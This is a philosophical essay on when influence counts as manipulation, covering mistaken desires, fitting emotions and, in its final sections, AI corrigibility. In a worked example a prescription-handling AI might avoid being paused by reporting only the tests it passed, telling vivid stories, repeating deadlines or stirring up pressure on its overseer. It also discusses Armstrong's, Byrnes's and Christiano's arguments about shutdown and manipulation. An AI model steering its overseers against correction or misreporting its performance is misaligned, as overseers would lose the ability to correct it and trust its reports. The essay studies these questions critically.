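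Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that his argument for this convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers who each consider the other's premises and reject them on grounds that are good by their own standards. One ends up wanting to maximise welfare, and the other wants people to treat each other on terms that no one could reasonably reject. To say which of them reasons ideally, we would have to know whose premises deserve belief, and that seems to require already knowing what is worth wanting. Smith now hopes to derive standards for desires from what it is to be an agent, much as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts.

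### A taste for fame

Suppose Tonya is a cellist who has never cared about being famous, and Irving is her agent, who earns a share of whatever she makes. He never lies to her. He takes her to dinners with celebrities, books her into halls with noisy audiences, and makes sure that her most pleasant evenings that year are the ones when strangers recognise her. By the end of the year, she wants to be famous for its own sake. She thinks fame is worth having, has rearranged her plans around it, and knows what she will have to give up for it. Irving then tells her exactly what he did and why, and she doesn't mind.

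The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had something like this in mind when he complained about advertising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he compared its targets to people possessed by demons that gave them a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Michael Phillips, who surveyed the evidence, thinks such critics vastly overestimate the power of advertisers, but Tonya's case assumes that the method works.

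| Standard for desires | Is Tonya's desire for fame a mistake? |
|---|---|
| It matches her own judgement | No |
| It rests on no false belief and serves her ends | No |
| Its object is worth wanting | Yes, if fame is not worth wanting, or not worth wanting so much |
| She would endorse it now if she were fully informed | Probably not |
| She would have endorsed acquiring it, had she been fully informed beforehand | Depends on what she was like and how likely she was to succeed |

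For a few months in the middle, Tonya may have longed for strangers to recognise her while thinking this ridiculous. Her desire would then have fallen short of Noggle's norm, and Irving could have been manipulating her as Satan tried to manipulate Christ. But her judgement has since changed to match her desire. If Irving had changed both together, there would never have been a mismatch.

Anyone who thinks that some things are not worth wanting can say that Irving manipulated Tonya, but must first decide whether fame is one of those things. Parfit's examples don't help much, because a desire for fame doesn't draw an arbitrary line in the way that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays does. Perhaps being known for playing well is worth something, but being known merely for being famous is not. Even if we settle that question, the view oddly implies that Irving would not have manipulated Tonya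 at all if he had used the same dinners and applause to give her a love of Bach, provided Bach is worth loving.

On Railton's view, the answer depends on when we ask. He says something is good for a person at a given time only if the facts that make it so exist then. Tonya's taste for fame is now one of the facts about her, so a fully informed version of the present Tonya would probably want her to keep it. But the test can't start only from what she wants after she has been influenced, because then any influencer, human or AI, could pass it by changing her thoroughly enough.

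The obvious remedy is to ask whether the earlier Tonya would have welcomed the desire for fame if she had been fully informed. She would know how happy she would be if she came to want fame and got it, and how miserable if she didn't get it. She might welcome the desire if her chances were good and reject it if they were poor, which seems a sensible way to judge what Irving did. She might also reject it because it would crowd out her string quartet, which she then loved more than anything. It is less clear why her earlier preferences should settle the matter, since people often outgrow what they loved. The remedy also fails for the schoolboy in the totalitarian state, who has no earlier preferences to consult.

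Tonya's desire for fame at first appears mistaken by Smith's 1994 test, because not every possible being would come to want fame. By the same reasoning, her love of the cello would be mistaken too. Smith avoided this by suggesting that, outside morality, everyone would converge on some version of a desire to satisfy whatever basic desires they happened to have. But then neither her love of the cello nor her desire for fame counts as mistaken.

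The Mistake Account can therefore count Irving as a manipulator only if Noggle adds a standard for what is worth wanting or a reason to side with the earlier Tonya. Theories based on the influencer's method can count him as one more easily. According to the encyclopedia, Eric Cave counts crude behavioural conditioning as "motive manipulation", which would plausibly cover the carefully chosen evenings. Klenk can say that Irving picked his method without caring whether it showed Tonya any reason to want fame, and Cohen can say that he operated her like a machine. None of them has to judge whether fame is worth wanting, but they do have to explain how Irving differs from a good music teacher, who also uses praise and treats to get a child to love something. Klenk has the clearest answer, since the teacher presumably cares whether the child comes to hear what is good in the music.

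Tonya's new desire will bring new feelings. If she walks into a restaurant and nobody looks up, she will feel humiliated, and her old friends from the quartet may tell her that she has nothing to feel humiliated about.

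## Whether emotions can be objectively unfitting

When Tonya's friends tell her she has nothing to feel humiliated about, they might mean that she is spoiling her own evening or being vain. But if they mean it literally, they think she has misread the situation, because it isn't humiliating when strangers in a restaurant carry on eating.

A person's emotion can be objectively unfitting only if emotions present their objects as being a certain way. Anger, for example, presents its object as a wrong, and grief presents its object as a loss.

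An unfitting emotion often comes with a false belief, but it can occur without one. Olson (2023) points out in *Rational Sentimentalism* that many people who are terrified of flying know that a plane crash is much less likely than a car crash. Suppose a ferry company shows such people film of a plane crash, with accurate accident figures in the caption. They believe the figures but still take the ferry. If the company has tricked them, the mistake is in their fear, not in their beliefs.

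### The wrong emotion, or too much of it

Noggle first assesses emotions by what a person wants and believes. Joy and hope are appropriate when someone wants something to be the case and thinks that it is or probably will be. Negative emotions are appropriate when someone wants it to be the case but thinks that it is not or is unlikely to be. This explains why Peter should not be delighted when Mary cancels a picnic he was looking forward to, but not which negative emotion he should feel, since sadness, anger, annoyance and shame all meet the condition.

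Peter has lost a pleasant afternoon, so sadness or regret fits. Anger would fit only if Mary had wronged him, and in Noggle's story she has no choice but to cancel the picnic. Paul wants Peter to be angry with her anyway, and he could encourage this without lying, by remarking that Peter has already bought the strawberries. If Mary had cancelled for a better invitation, some anger would fit, and Paul's remark might only help Peter notice a real slight.

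An emotion can also be of the right kind but too strong. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, gives the example of a friend who is twenty minutes late for lunch, which is a reason to be a bit annoyed but not furious. Achs and Na'aman, in *The Subtleties of Fit*, add that an emotion can last too long. A mild joke does not merit a month of laughter, and regret about a mistake often stops being fitting even though the mistake is still just as regrettable.

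This matters for manipulation because an influencer can prolong an emotion after it has stopped being fitting. Suppose Tonya once forgot Irving's birthday, and six years later he still mentions it whenever he wants a favour. A little guilt was fitting at the time, but it should have faded by now.

Some philosophers would say that Tonya's guilt still fits but has become unhelpful. Dan Moller takes this view of grief: a terrible loss merits lasting grief, even if the mourner has good reasons to let it fade. Achs and Na'aman reply that someone still laughing at a joke after a month seems to be treating it as much funnier than it could be. Their reply is convincing for jokes and forgotten birthdays, but less so for the death of a child, where a parent may feel that no amount of grief would be too much.

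### Hansel's sulk and Jill's job

Noggle's other ideal is that an emotion should make a fact stand out only as much as it matters. This builds on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions draw our attention to a few of the many things we could notice. Fear, for example, makes it hard to ignore an approaching tornado.

Gretel already knows where Hansel would rather eat, so she learns nothing new about his preference when he sulks about the restaurant. Some sympathy may well be fitting, since he may really be disappointed. But his disappointment is too small a matter to decide where they eat when it is her turn to choose.

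When Jack reminds Jill of the possible layoffs, her anxiety may entirely fit the threat to her job. The fault is that it dominates a conversation about whose family to visit for the holidays.

If visiting Jill's family meant buying expensive flights, her job would be relevant, and the reminder might help her think about the decision. Jack might then not be manipulating her by an objective standard, though he could still be a bully. He would still be manipulating her by the influencer's standard if he thought her job had nothing to do with the decision.

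Noggle acknowledges in a note that emotions also help determine what is important to us. Gretel presumably loves Hansel, so his disappointments matter more to her than a stranger's would. The weight his preference deserves therefore depends partly on how she feels about him. But they were already fond of each other when they agreed to take turns, and his sulking gives her no reason to count that fondness twice.

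### The moralistic fallacy

In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued that people often confuse whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is good to feel it. People commit what they called the "moralistic fallacy" when they infer that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong or vicious to feel it. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, repeats their example of a man who perhaps ought not to grieve for his wife, because his grief will harm their children. It does not follow that her death isn't sad.

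D'Arms gave more examples in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. If someone makes a cutting joke about your friend, you may think you ought to be angry and not amused, but the joke may still be funny. If you have to clean a young soldier's disfiguring wound, it would be better for him if you felt no disgust, but this doesn't make the wound any less disgusting.

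Whether an emotion is useful is also a separate question from whether it is fitting. In one of Pál-Wallin's cases, a hiker meets a growling bear. Fear is fitting, even if it makes escape harder. Unfitting emotions can be useful or even admirable. D'Arms describes someone who laughs sincerely at the boss's joke and later realises that it was feeble. In their 2023 book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, which Olson reviews, D'Arms and Jacobson discuss a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. They think guilt does not fit what he did, but we should admire him for feeling it.

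| Emotion | Does it fit? | Is it good to feel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust at the soldier's wound | Yes | No, because it may hurt him |
| Fear of the bear | Yes | No, if it makes escape harder |
| Amusement at the boss's feeble joke | No | Yes, because it pleases the boss |
| The blameless driver's guilt | No | Yes, according to D'Arms and Jacobson |

Achs and Na'aman describe a difference that helps separate the two questions. Considerations that bear on fit can change an emotion directly. If you are proud of a famous general's victories and discover that he was not your ancestor, the discovery can end your pride by itself. By contrast, if you learn that your blame is making someone defensive, you may try to control the blame, but you have learned nothing about whether they deserve it.

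An account of manipulation must separate whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is morally objectionable. Otherwise, it would count comedians as manipulators whenever they made people laugh at jokes in bad taste. Suppose Irving tells an obscene and very funny joke at a wake, and Tonya laughs. He may have behaved badly, and she may wish she had kept a straight face. But the joke is funny, so her amusement is fitting, and he has not tricked her into a faulty emotion.

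An emotion can be useful without being fitting. Imagine a mother who pretends to be terrified whenever a car creeps past in a car park, so that her small son will be frightened of cars. His fear may save his life, but it is much greater than a car moving at walking pace deserves. On the trickery view, she has manipulated him, probably with good reason. If we judged his fear only by its usefulness, we would find no fault in it, and so no manipulation for her to justify.

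Influencers can also prevent a fitting emotion. Suppose a guide chats about football while she and a hiker back away from the bear, and the hiker is less afraid than the danger warrants as a result. It seems harsh to call this manipulation, since people do not fall short just by lacking a fitting emotion. Nobody has to laugh at every funny joke or mourn every death in the newspaper. The hiker's calm would be a fault if it led her to take the bear too lightly, as a soothing cigarette advertisement may lead smokers to take cancer too lightly.

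### Whether moral judgements ever bear on fit

Yao agrees that an emotion does not become unfitting because it has bad consequences or because someone has a duty not to feel it. But Yao thinks that moral criticism of how a person sees the world does bear on fit.

Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, takes an example from D'Arms and Jacobson's book. Ben is ashamed of his parents because they were impoverished immigrants. Beth tells him he shouldn't be, since he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson say this is the wrong kind of reason, because it does not bear on whether his shame is accurate. Yao suggests that Beth may instead think people should base their self-esteem only on things they are responsible for, and that anyone who did so would see that Ben has nothing to be ashamed of. Beth could be wrong about this, but her point would still be about whether Ben's shame is fitting.

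D'Arms and Jacobson argue that the emotions a virtuous person feels are not always the fitting ones. In a battle that his side must not lose, they say, a brave warrior may feel no fear even though fear would be fitting. This shows at most that good people sometimes lack a fitting emotion. The lorry driver is a better example for them, because he is admirable for having an emotion that they think is unfitting.

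Yao seems to be right about Ben. Suppose his classmates have made him ashamed of his parents by mocking their clothes. To call his shame faulty, we have to think that poverty is nothing to be ashamed of. Most of us do think so, but this is an ethical judgement that we could not reach just by studying what shame is. Fit can still be objective if some ethical judgements are true whatever anyone thinks. But people who disagree about what is shameful will also disagree about whether Ben's classmates manipulated him.

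### Giving reasons for what we feel

Some emotions are so unfitting that hardly anyone would defend them. Othello's jealousy is one, because Desdemona has been faithful. Pál-Wallin gives another, an adult's terror of a cocker spaniel puppy. Othello's mistake is partly an ordinary false belief, so even someone who doubts that emotions have standards of their own can accept that he has gone wrong. Terror of the puppy is better evidence for such standards, because a person can feel it while knowing that the puppy is harmless.

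People also argue about emotions as if there were a right answer. In the interview with Scarantino, D'Arms says that when two people disagree about whether it is shameful to back down from a fight, they are not disagreeing about how many people would be ashamed of it. He also describes a gay teenager whose family and society condemn homosexuality. The boy has become convinced that nothing is wrong with being gay, but he still feels deeply ashamed. When he says that being gay isn't shameful, he can't be reporting his own feelings or those of the people around him, since he feels ashamed and they disapprove.

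D'Arms compares how we regulate our emotions to a cooling system. We can ask whether the system keeps the room at the temperature we set, and whether we set the right temperature. Similarly, people can ask whether they are ashamed only of what they consider shameful, and whether they are right about what is shameful. The second question would make little sense if their own opinion determined what is shameful.

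These arguments show that people treat fit as objective, but people could be wrong to do so. Astrologers also give reasons and correct one another's mistakes. D'Arms replies that theoretical doubts about what is funny or shameful are hard to live by, because we will keep feeling amusement and shame whatever we conclude. This is probably true, but being unable to give up a practice doesn't show that the practice is accurate.

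### Disagreement about how much anger is due

Emotions may have an objective standard that is merely imprecise. That would explain the disagreements between reasonable people that led Noggle to doubt in 1996 that such a standard exists. Suppose we rate anger from 0 to 10, and reasonable people differ over whether a certain broken promise deserves a 3, a 4 or a 5, but all agree that 9 is too much. If Paul raises Peter's anger about the promise from 4 to 9, he gives Peter a faulty emotion, even though nobody can say whether 4 was exactly right.

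But this reply leaves influencers free to adjust emotions within the reasonable range. Paul can raise Peter's anger from 3 to 5, for example, and an account based on unfitting emotions gives us no grounds for complaint. Likewise, a newspaper could keep its readers as angry as they could reasonably be about every story it reported. We might still object that it directed their attention to the wrong stories or hid facts that would have calmed them down.

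Disagreements between cultures are often deeper. D'Arms and Jacobson think that people everywhere feel certain emotions, including fear, anger, shame and envy. Someone who feels shame wants to withdraw and hide whatever they are ashamed of. D'Arms says that cultures with different ideas of what is shameful give competing answers to the question of when to feel this way. On this view, a culture can be wrong about what is shameful, as it can be wrong about medicine.

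Yao objects that some emotions may exist only in particular cultures. Perhaps only people raised in cultures shaped by Judaism and Christianity feel a certain mixture of guilt and fear, and only people raised in cultures shaped by Confucianism feel a certain mixture of shame and anger. Yao also asks why the needs of a science should decide which emotions we take seriously, since gratitude, love and hope are not on D'Arms and Jacobson's provisional list.

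If an emotion exists in only one culture, that culture's values may determine when it fits. An influencer or a target could still be mistaken about those values, so the standard would be objective in the sense used here. But it would be harder to say that everyone in the culture was wrong about when the emotion fits. This is less of a problem when a regime teaches children to fear and despise foreigners, because people in every culture know what fear and contempt are.

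### Danger and the emotionless alien

A different worry is that danger and shamefulness might exist only because human beings feel fear and shame. D'Arms and Jacobson accept a version of this. D'Arms points out that you can choke on a cherry, but it would be odd to call cherries dangerous. A possible harm must be bad enough and likely enough to count as a danger, and the harms and probabilities themselves don't determine how bad or how likely is enough.

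D'Arms imagines a rational alien without emotions. It would understand that some risks are greater than others and adjust its behaviour smoothly to the size of each, but it would not see why we call some of them "dangers" and treat those differently. Parents can also agree on how often heading a football gives children concussion and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. D'Arms concludes that to call something dangerous is to say that it merits fear.

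This does not make fit a matter of opinion. Which mushrooms are poisonous to us depends on the human body, but believing that a death cap is safe does not make it so. Similarly, whether tap water is dangerous could depend on the human capacity for fear without depending on what a bottled-water salesman or his customer thinks of it.

Circularity is a more serious problem. If fear fits what is dangerous, and what is dangerous is whatever merits fear, we still don't know when to be afraid. D'Arms and Jacobson try to say more in their book. To show that anger is sometimes fitting, they argue that it reflects a "deep" and "wide" human concern with what people do and why. The concern is deep because getting rid of it would be impossible or would mean giving up a great deal, and wide because it shows up in many commitments and tendencies besides anger.

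Olson objects that fear of outsiders may also reflect a deep and wide concern, and this would not make it fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson anticipate this objection, replying that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies. Olson asks why it could not also undermine anger, and complains that it remains unclear what fit is and how we could know about it. Others have criticised the theory's foundations. *The alchemists* (2025) questions whether D'Arms and Jacobson can ground values in facts about human sentiments and also treat those values as fundamental. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges their claim that nobody can say when fear, pride and amusement fit without referring to those emotions. If Berker is right about fear, it may be possible to explain when fear is fitting without circularity.

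We can often identify manipulation without settling this dispute, because we can compare one fear with another. Suppose a woman's yearly chance of dying in a car is one in 10,000, and her chance of dying from tap water is one in 10 million. If a salesman makes her more afraid of the water than of driving, at least one of her fears is out of proportion, wherever we draw the line between dangerous and safe. The comparison works best for similar harms, since people may have good reason to dread a slow death more than a quick one.

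It also works for the racist who collects true stories about crimes committed by one group. If his listeners come to fear neighbours from that group more than neighbours from their own who are just as likely to harm them, he has distorted their fears. We can say this without knowing exactly how much fear any neighbour deserves.

### What a person has to lose

Grief over the same event can be fitting for one person and not for another. Suppose Tonya goes to the funeral of an uncle she met twice, and Irving makes her feel ashamed that she isn't crying. Her shame is unfitting because she has lost very little. If he gently encouraged her cousin, whom the uncle brought up, to stop pretending that nothing had happened, he might be doing the cousin a kindness.

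Achs and Na'aman describe several cases in which whether an emotion is fitting depends on the position of the person who feels it. Rose is filled with pride when she reads that a stranger has won an award. The award is something to be proud of, but Rose has no connection to the winner. In another case, two teams are racing to find a cure for a disease. The losing team's failure is disappointing, but it doesn't seem fitting for a member of the winning team to be disappointed by it.

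Pál-Wallin goes further and argues that fit is always relative to the person. On this view, emotions express what people care about. They don't represent their objects at all, so fit can't consist in representing them correctly. To find out whether an emotion fits, we have to consider everything that matters to the person who feels it. Even the hiker's fear of the bear fits only because she wants to go on living.

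Such a standard can still be objective, since people can be wrong about what they care about. Irving and Tonya may both assume that she hardly minded losing her uncle, until she finds one of his letters a month later and can't finish reading it.

Caring about something does not make every emotion about it fitting. Consider a husband who wants above all for his wife to obey him. When she goes out with her friends, disappointment may be fitting, since he hasn't got what he wanted. Anger would not fit, however much he minds, because she has done him no wrong. Grief, hope and disappointment depend heavily on what a person values, whereas anger and guilt depend more on what people have done to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if Tonya is planning something seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her when he makes her feel guilty about it. That could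 be true even if she did not care about the people she was going to hurt.

Relationships matter for guilt too. In Greek myth, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can succeed at Troy. D'Arms and Jacobson argue that even if he did what he morally ought to do, guilt would be fitting because he betrayed her. Olson replies that the betrayal may have been wrong in one respect even if the act was right overall. On either view, to judge whether a guilt trip is unfair, we need to know whom the target let down and what she owed them, as well as whether she did the right thing.

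Tonya's evening in the restaurant involves both kinds of emotion. She wants strangers to recognise her and they haven't, so some disappointment is appropriate by Noggle's rule. Humiliation would require something more, such as a loss of standing, and the other diners don't think less of her, because they don't know who she is. Her friends are therefore right about the humiliation. It would be harder for them to show that her disappointment was unfitting, because Irving gave her the desire that makes it fit. They could try to persuade her that fame is not worth wanting. Or they could remind her how much she used to enjoy playing quartets with them. If she finds that she still cares about that more than about being famous, she may realise that she has let strangers upset her too much.

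## What an AI would need to know to apply these standards

Tonya's friends know what happened in the restaurant and have known her for years, so they can tell her that nobody humiliated her. An AI that tries not to manipulate people needs the same sort of knowledge, often about people it has only just met. Whether it also has to know what they value depends on the standard it applies and on what it is trying to influence.

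Suppose an AI system handles repeat prescriptions for a chain of pharmacies. Last week it approved a wrong dose, which a pharmacist caught in time. Ruth oversees the system and must decide whether to pause it for two weeks while engineers look for a fault. If she does, pharmacists will do the work by hand, and some patients will get their medicines a day late. The pharmacies want her answer by five o'clock on Friday so they can arrange extra staff. Before then, the AI could report its test results, vividly describe the patients who would have to wait, or keep mentioning the deadline.

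Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, points out that an AI could prevent a shutdown by disabling the button or by talking its overseer out of wanting to press it, and that neither would be corrigible. But the AI can't solve the problem by keeping quiet, because Ruth needs its advice. It has information about its own performance that she lacks.

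### What the AI must know about Ruth and the pause

| What the AI does | What it must know about the system and the patients | What it must know about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Reports test results | Which tests it passed and failed, and how likely a fault is | What she knows already, what she will infer from the report, and which results matter to her decision |
| Describes patients | How many would wait, how much harm this would do, and whether the patient it describes is typical | How worried she is, how worried she should be, and how the description will affect her |
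| Mentions the deadline | Whether the deadline is real, and what happens if she misses it | What she judges best, and whether another reminder would help her act on that judgement or wear her down |

Most of what an AI would need to know is ordinary fact. If the AI reports only the tests it passed, as the engineer with the software upgrade did, it makes Ruth more confident than the full record would, and nobody needs to know what she values to see that. An AI that gave her a short list of every result would be fairly safe from this mistake.

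But a real system may have thousands of results, and then it has to choose which to mention. Suppose a pause would delay 40 prescriptions, and that if the system has a fault, letting it run for two more weeks would give one patient a dangerous dose. Let p be the chance of a fault and N the number of delays worth accepting to prevent one dangerous dose. Ruth should then pause if p is more than 40 / N. One failed test should raise her estimate of p from 5 to 10 per cent.

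| Delays worth accepting to prevent one dangerous dose | Pause if the chance of a fault is above | Without the failed test (5%) | With the failed test (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | Continue | Continue |
| 500 | 8% | Continue | Pause |
| 2,000 | 2% | Pause | Pause |

The failed test changes what Ruth should do only in the middle row. To know whether the test matters, the AI needs some idea of N, which testing can't reveal. The AI may also have to decide whose N to use. If Ruth would accept only 50 delays to prevent a dangerous dose, she would let the system run until a fault was 80 per cent likely, and most people would say she had her priorities wrong.

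Describing the patients involves values more directly. Suppose the AI tells Ruth about a widower who will run out of heart tablets on Sunday. If the other 39 patients have a week's supply left, he is a misleading example, and the AI can see this in its records. But even if he is typical, the AI has to judge how much his missed tablets should worry her. That depends partly on what she cares about, and perhaps on what she ought to care about.

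The AI could try to be fair by describing a patient who receives a dangerous dose as vividly as one whose dose is late. This would be better than setting a moving story about delays against a percentage for dosing errors. But the two harms aren't equally bad, so Ruth could still worry about them in the wrong proportion. The AI would have to know at least roughly how much worse a dangerous dose is than a late one. Most people would agree on a rough answer, which is enough to rule out the crudest distortions.

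Reminders about the deadline seem easier to assess, because akrasia depends on Ruth's own judgement. If she thinks a pause is best but lets the system run just to stop the messages, she has made a mistake by her own standards. The AI can recognise this without knowing whether a pause is best, and she may have told it what she thinks. But reminders can change her judgement. If by the fifth one she sincerely believes that meeting the deadline matters more than finding the fault, the AI has to know whether she is right.

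The AI could also keep itself running without causing any mistake. Suppose it warns all the pharmacies that a pause is possible, and by Friday afternoon so many angry managers have called Ruth that pausing is no longer worth the trouble. She correctly recognizes this and lets the system run. As with the camping trip, the AI has changed her situation without misleading her about it, so a rule against inducing mistakes would not forbid this.

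### A sincere AI with bad values

The AI needs to know far less under the influencer's standard. It only has to avoid making Ruth more or less worried than it thinks she should be, and doesn't have to work out how worried she should actually be. This is an advantage if the AI should always be able to tell whether it is breaking the rule.

But suppose its training has led it to believe that late deliveries are terrible and that dosing errors hardly matter as long as pharmacists usually notice them. It tells Ruth about the widower because it thinks she should be thinking about him, and plays down the wrong dose because it thinks she is making too much of it. By the influencer's standard it has not manipulated her, and the worse its values are, the more that standard lets it do to her as long as it is sincere.

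Byrnes observes that people who are good at changing what others want tend to describe themselves as giving counsel or inspiration. He suspects that a very capable AI could similarly shift a whole society's norms towards its own goal while telling itself that it was only being helpful.

An objective standard would not automatically make the AI behave better. It has to apply the standard using its own beliefs, so it would conclude that Ruth's alarm about the widower was fitting and carry on. But other people can then say that it applied the standard wrongly, which they could not say if the standard were sincerity, because the AI would already have met it. Engineers can check Ruth's beliefs after the conversation against the full test record and train the AI to do better.

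### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argues that an AI can't reliably avoid manipulating people unless it knows what they value. He imagines a valet whose elderly billionaire employer wants to look through the family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to see them all, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting the right pictures on top. The valet would do better to choose a representative selection, and better still to ask his employer what he wants to judge by.

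The case becomes harder if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it with a little coaxing. It is also harder if he is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then. Or he might want to leave the money to a good charity, have only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, and ask the valet to teach him. The valet could then direct him towards animals, medical research or low administrative costs, and any of these would fit what he vaguely cares about now.

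Armstrong's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI can't avoid manipulation just by avoiding certain techniques, such as threats and tricks, because a persuasive enough AI could get people to the same place by pleasant means.
2. So we have to judge its influence by the outcome, comparing what the person now believes, values or does with some ideal version of that outcome.
3. The ideal outcome depends on what the person truly values, and people's values are vague, contradictory and easy to change.
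4. So an AI has to do almost all the work of establishing people's values before it can avoid manipulating them.
5. An AI that had done this work could simply promote those values, and corrigibility would add little.

Noggle and others who judge manipulation by its direction would accept much of the first premise, since they think almost no technique is manipulative in itself. But Armstrong supports the premise by imagining an AI that could convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle conversation, and that conversation already violates an evidence ideal. If the AI could convince Ruth that the system was safe whether or not it was, her belief would not be responding to the evidence, and we can say so without knowing anything about her values.

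This also casts doubt on the second premise, because an evidence ideal covers what a belief is based on as well as its content, so it is not purely a test of outcomes. The third premise is false of many beliefs, since whether the system failed four tests does not depend on what anyone values. It is more plausible for attention and emotion, because what is relevant to Ruth and what should worry her depend partly on her concerns. It is most plausible for the billionaire who wants to learn what to care about.

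An objective standard for desires may even make the AI's task harder. If some things are worth wanting whatever anyone thinks, an AI that helped the billionaire choose a charity would have to know which things those are, and it could not learn this even from a complete record of everything he had ever wanted. So objective standards weaken Armstrong's argument about beliefs but can strengthen it about desires.

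Armstrong limits his claim to what he calls strong corrigibility, and says it matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. He thinks weaker versions could serve as "training wheels" while people build something better. Ruth's decision lasts two weeks and concerns one system, so an AI could advise her well with much less knowledge than it would need to advise a government about the next century.

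### The argument from changeable goals

Eight years later, Byrnes reached a similar conclusion by a different route. His argument can be put like this:

1. An AI that helps people, or stays under their control, must not get its own way by changing what they want.
2. People's goals are not settled, and almost anything an AI tells them might change those goals.
3. So the AI needs a principled way to separate good changes, such as those that come from counsel, from bad ones.
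4. The ordinary way of separating them relies on an incoherent idea of free will, and nobody has found a satisfactory replacement.
5. So there is probably no definition of manipulation that would be much use in building safe AI.

The fourth premise rests on a theory about how people think. According to Byrnes, we say that Bob manipulated Ahmed when we trace Ahmed's action back to Bob's will and not to Ahmed's own. This treats a person's will as uncaused, but Ahmed's deepest desires also come from his upbringing, circumstances and biology. Byrnes argues that the better an AI can predict people, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision was really theirs. He adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" are partly words of approval and disapproval.

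Objective standards offer a way to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence without assuming that choices are uncaused. All of Ruth's beliefs have causes. If she believes the system is unreliable because the AI told her about the four tests it failed, her belief has a good cause. Her belief would have a bad cause if she thought the system was reliable because the AI left those failures out. An AI could tell these cases apart even if it could perfectly predict her belief in each.

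This answers Byrnes for beliefs, but he is mainly worried about desires, and philosophers can't agree on what would count as a mistaken desire. He works on AI whose motives would loosely resemble human ones, and he needs an idea of manipulation that engineers could build into such a system and that would survive as it learned more. A correct standard is little help to him if nobody knows how to train it into a machine. He makes no claim about today's language models.

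One replacement Byrnes discusses is to compare what a person comes to want with what she would have concluded on her own, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. The AI would be counselling her if it moved her towards those conclusions and manipulating her if it moved her away. This standard is close to Railton's fully informed Lonnie-Plus. Byrnes thinks it is worth considering, but he doubts that reflection always has a definite result and has no idea what training would give an AI such an abstract motive.

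He also discusses a stopgap that Max Harms proposed in 2024, which would penalise an AI for any change in people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want, though he later added that this might be an overstatement. The pause case suggests why, since news of the failed tests may make Ruth want a pause without necessarily changing how much she cares about her patients. A rule that protected only what she wants for its own sake would let the AI report the tests.

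Another proposal is that the AI should inform people without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes replies that nobody can explain something difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and that explaining difficult things is what he most wants advanced AI for. This seems right, but the AI could care whether Ruth understands the test results without caring whether she pauses it. One test is whether it works as hard to correct her when she underrates a failure as when she overrates one. Byrnes would answer that beliefs and desires are too entangled for this to be a full solution, and he may be right about questions bigger than a two-week pause.

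In the comments on Byrnes's post, John Wentworth argued that a useful definition of manipulation probably exists. A general intelligence has to split problems into smaller ones, he reasoned, and if the parts working on them kept overwriting each other's goals, it would never finish anything. So any such mind must have found some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another. Byrnes doubted that human minds have such separate parts. Even if they do, each part presumably gets a definite task from the rest of the mind, whereas people asking an AI for advice are often still working out what they want.

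### Looking at what the AI is trying to do

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose work Armstrong was criticising, replied to Armstrong's post that we can look at what the AI is trying to achieve, as well as its techniques and their results. If asked whether he wanted an AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation was. He would ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it answered "To get you to believe X", he would tell it to stop influencing him in ways he didn't endorse, and a corrigible AI would change its behaviour.

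To carry on, an AI would have to lie to him or ignore him. If it lied, he could ask further questions and look for inconsistencies, so it would have to tell many more lies and keep them consistent. Christiano thought that a series of such tests could separate a corrigible AI from one trying to deceive him, with no unclear cases in between.

In the pause case, an AI would fail Christiano's test if it talked about the widower because it didn't want Ruth to switch it off. To apply the test, the AI doesn't need to know how much worry is fitting, only that it has a motive she would object to. The test is a form of the target's standard, but it uses Ruth's opinion of how the AI should influence her, not her opinion about the pause. So it allows an honest argument to change her mind, which the plain target's standard did not.

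Armstrong answered that it is easy to mislead people with true statements. If asked what he was trying to do, the valet could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Another commenter described an AI that hides nothing. It tells Christiano that he probably ought to value X, offers to go through the arguments for and against, and answers all his questions honestly. But its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased and it is very good at explaining, so it convinces him of something false.

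Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted an AI that helps people the way they want to be helped, and did not expect it to prevent moral errors, which people also make when they think alone. He thought the AI should answer to the user as she is now, even though her values may change, and should try to let them change only in ways she wants. The commenter worried that small errors in judging which changes she wants could add up to a large drift, and that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change. Christiano agreed that these problems were worth listing but thought them less urgent than corrigibility itself.

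His reply does show that an AI can avoid one important sort of manipulation while knowing little about values. The reply is weakest against the AI that sincerely thinks late deliveries are terrible. That AI would say, if asked, that it mentioned the widower because it wanted Ruth to see how much a pause would hurt people, and further questions would reveal no inconsistency. If Ruth approved of the answer, only her own judgement could protect her from the AI's bad judgement.

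### Making do with less knowledge

Armstrong suggests that an AI could aim for a range of acceptable outcomes. Suppose it knows only that reasonable people would accept between 200 and 2,000 delayed prescriptions to prevent one dangerous dose. It can then tell that a pause is wrong if the chance of a fault is below 2 per cent and right if it is above 20 per cent. It can leave the decision to Ruth if the chance is between those figures. It can also tell that it should mention the failed test, because the result would change some reasonable people's decisions.

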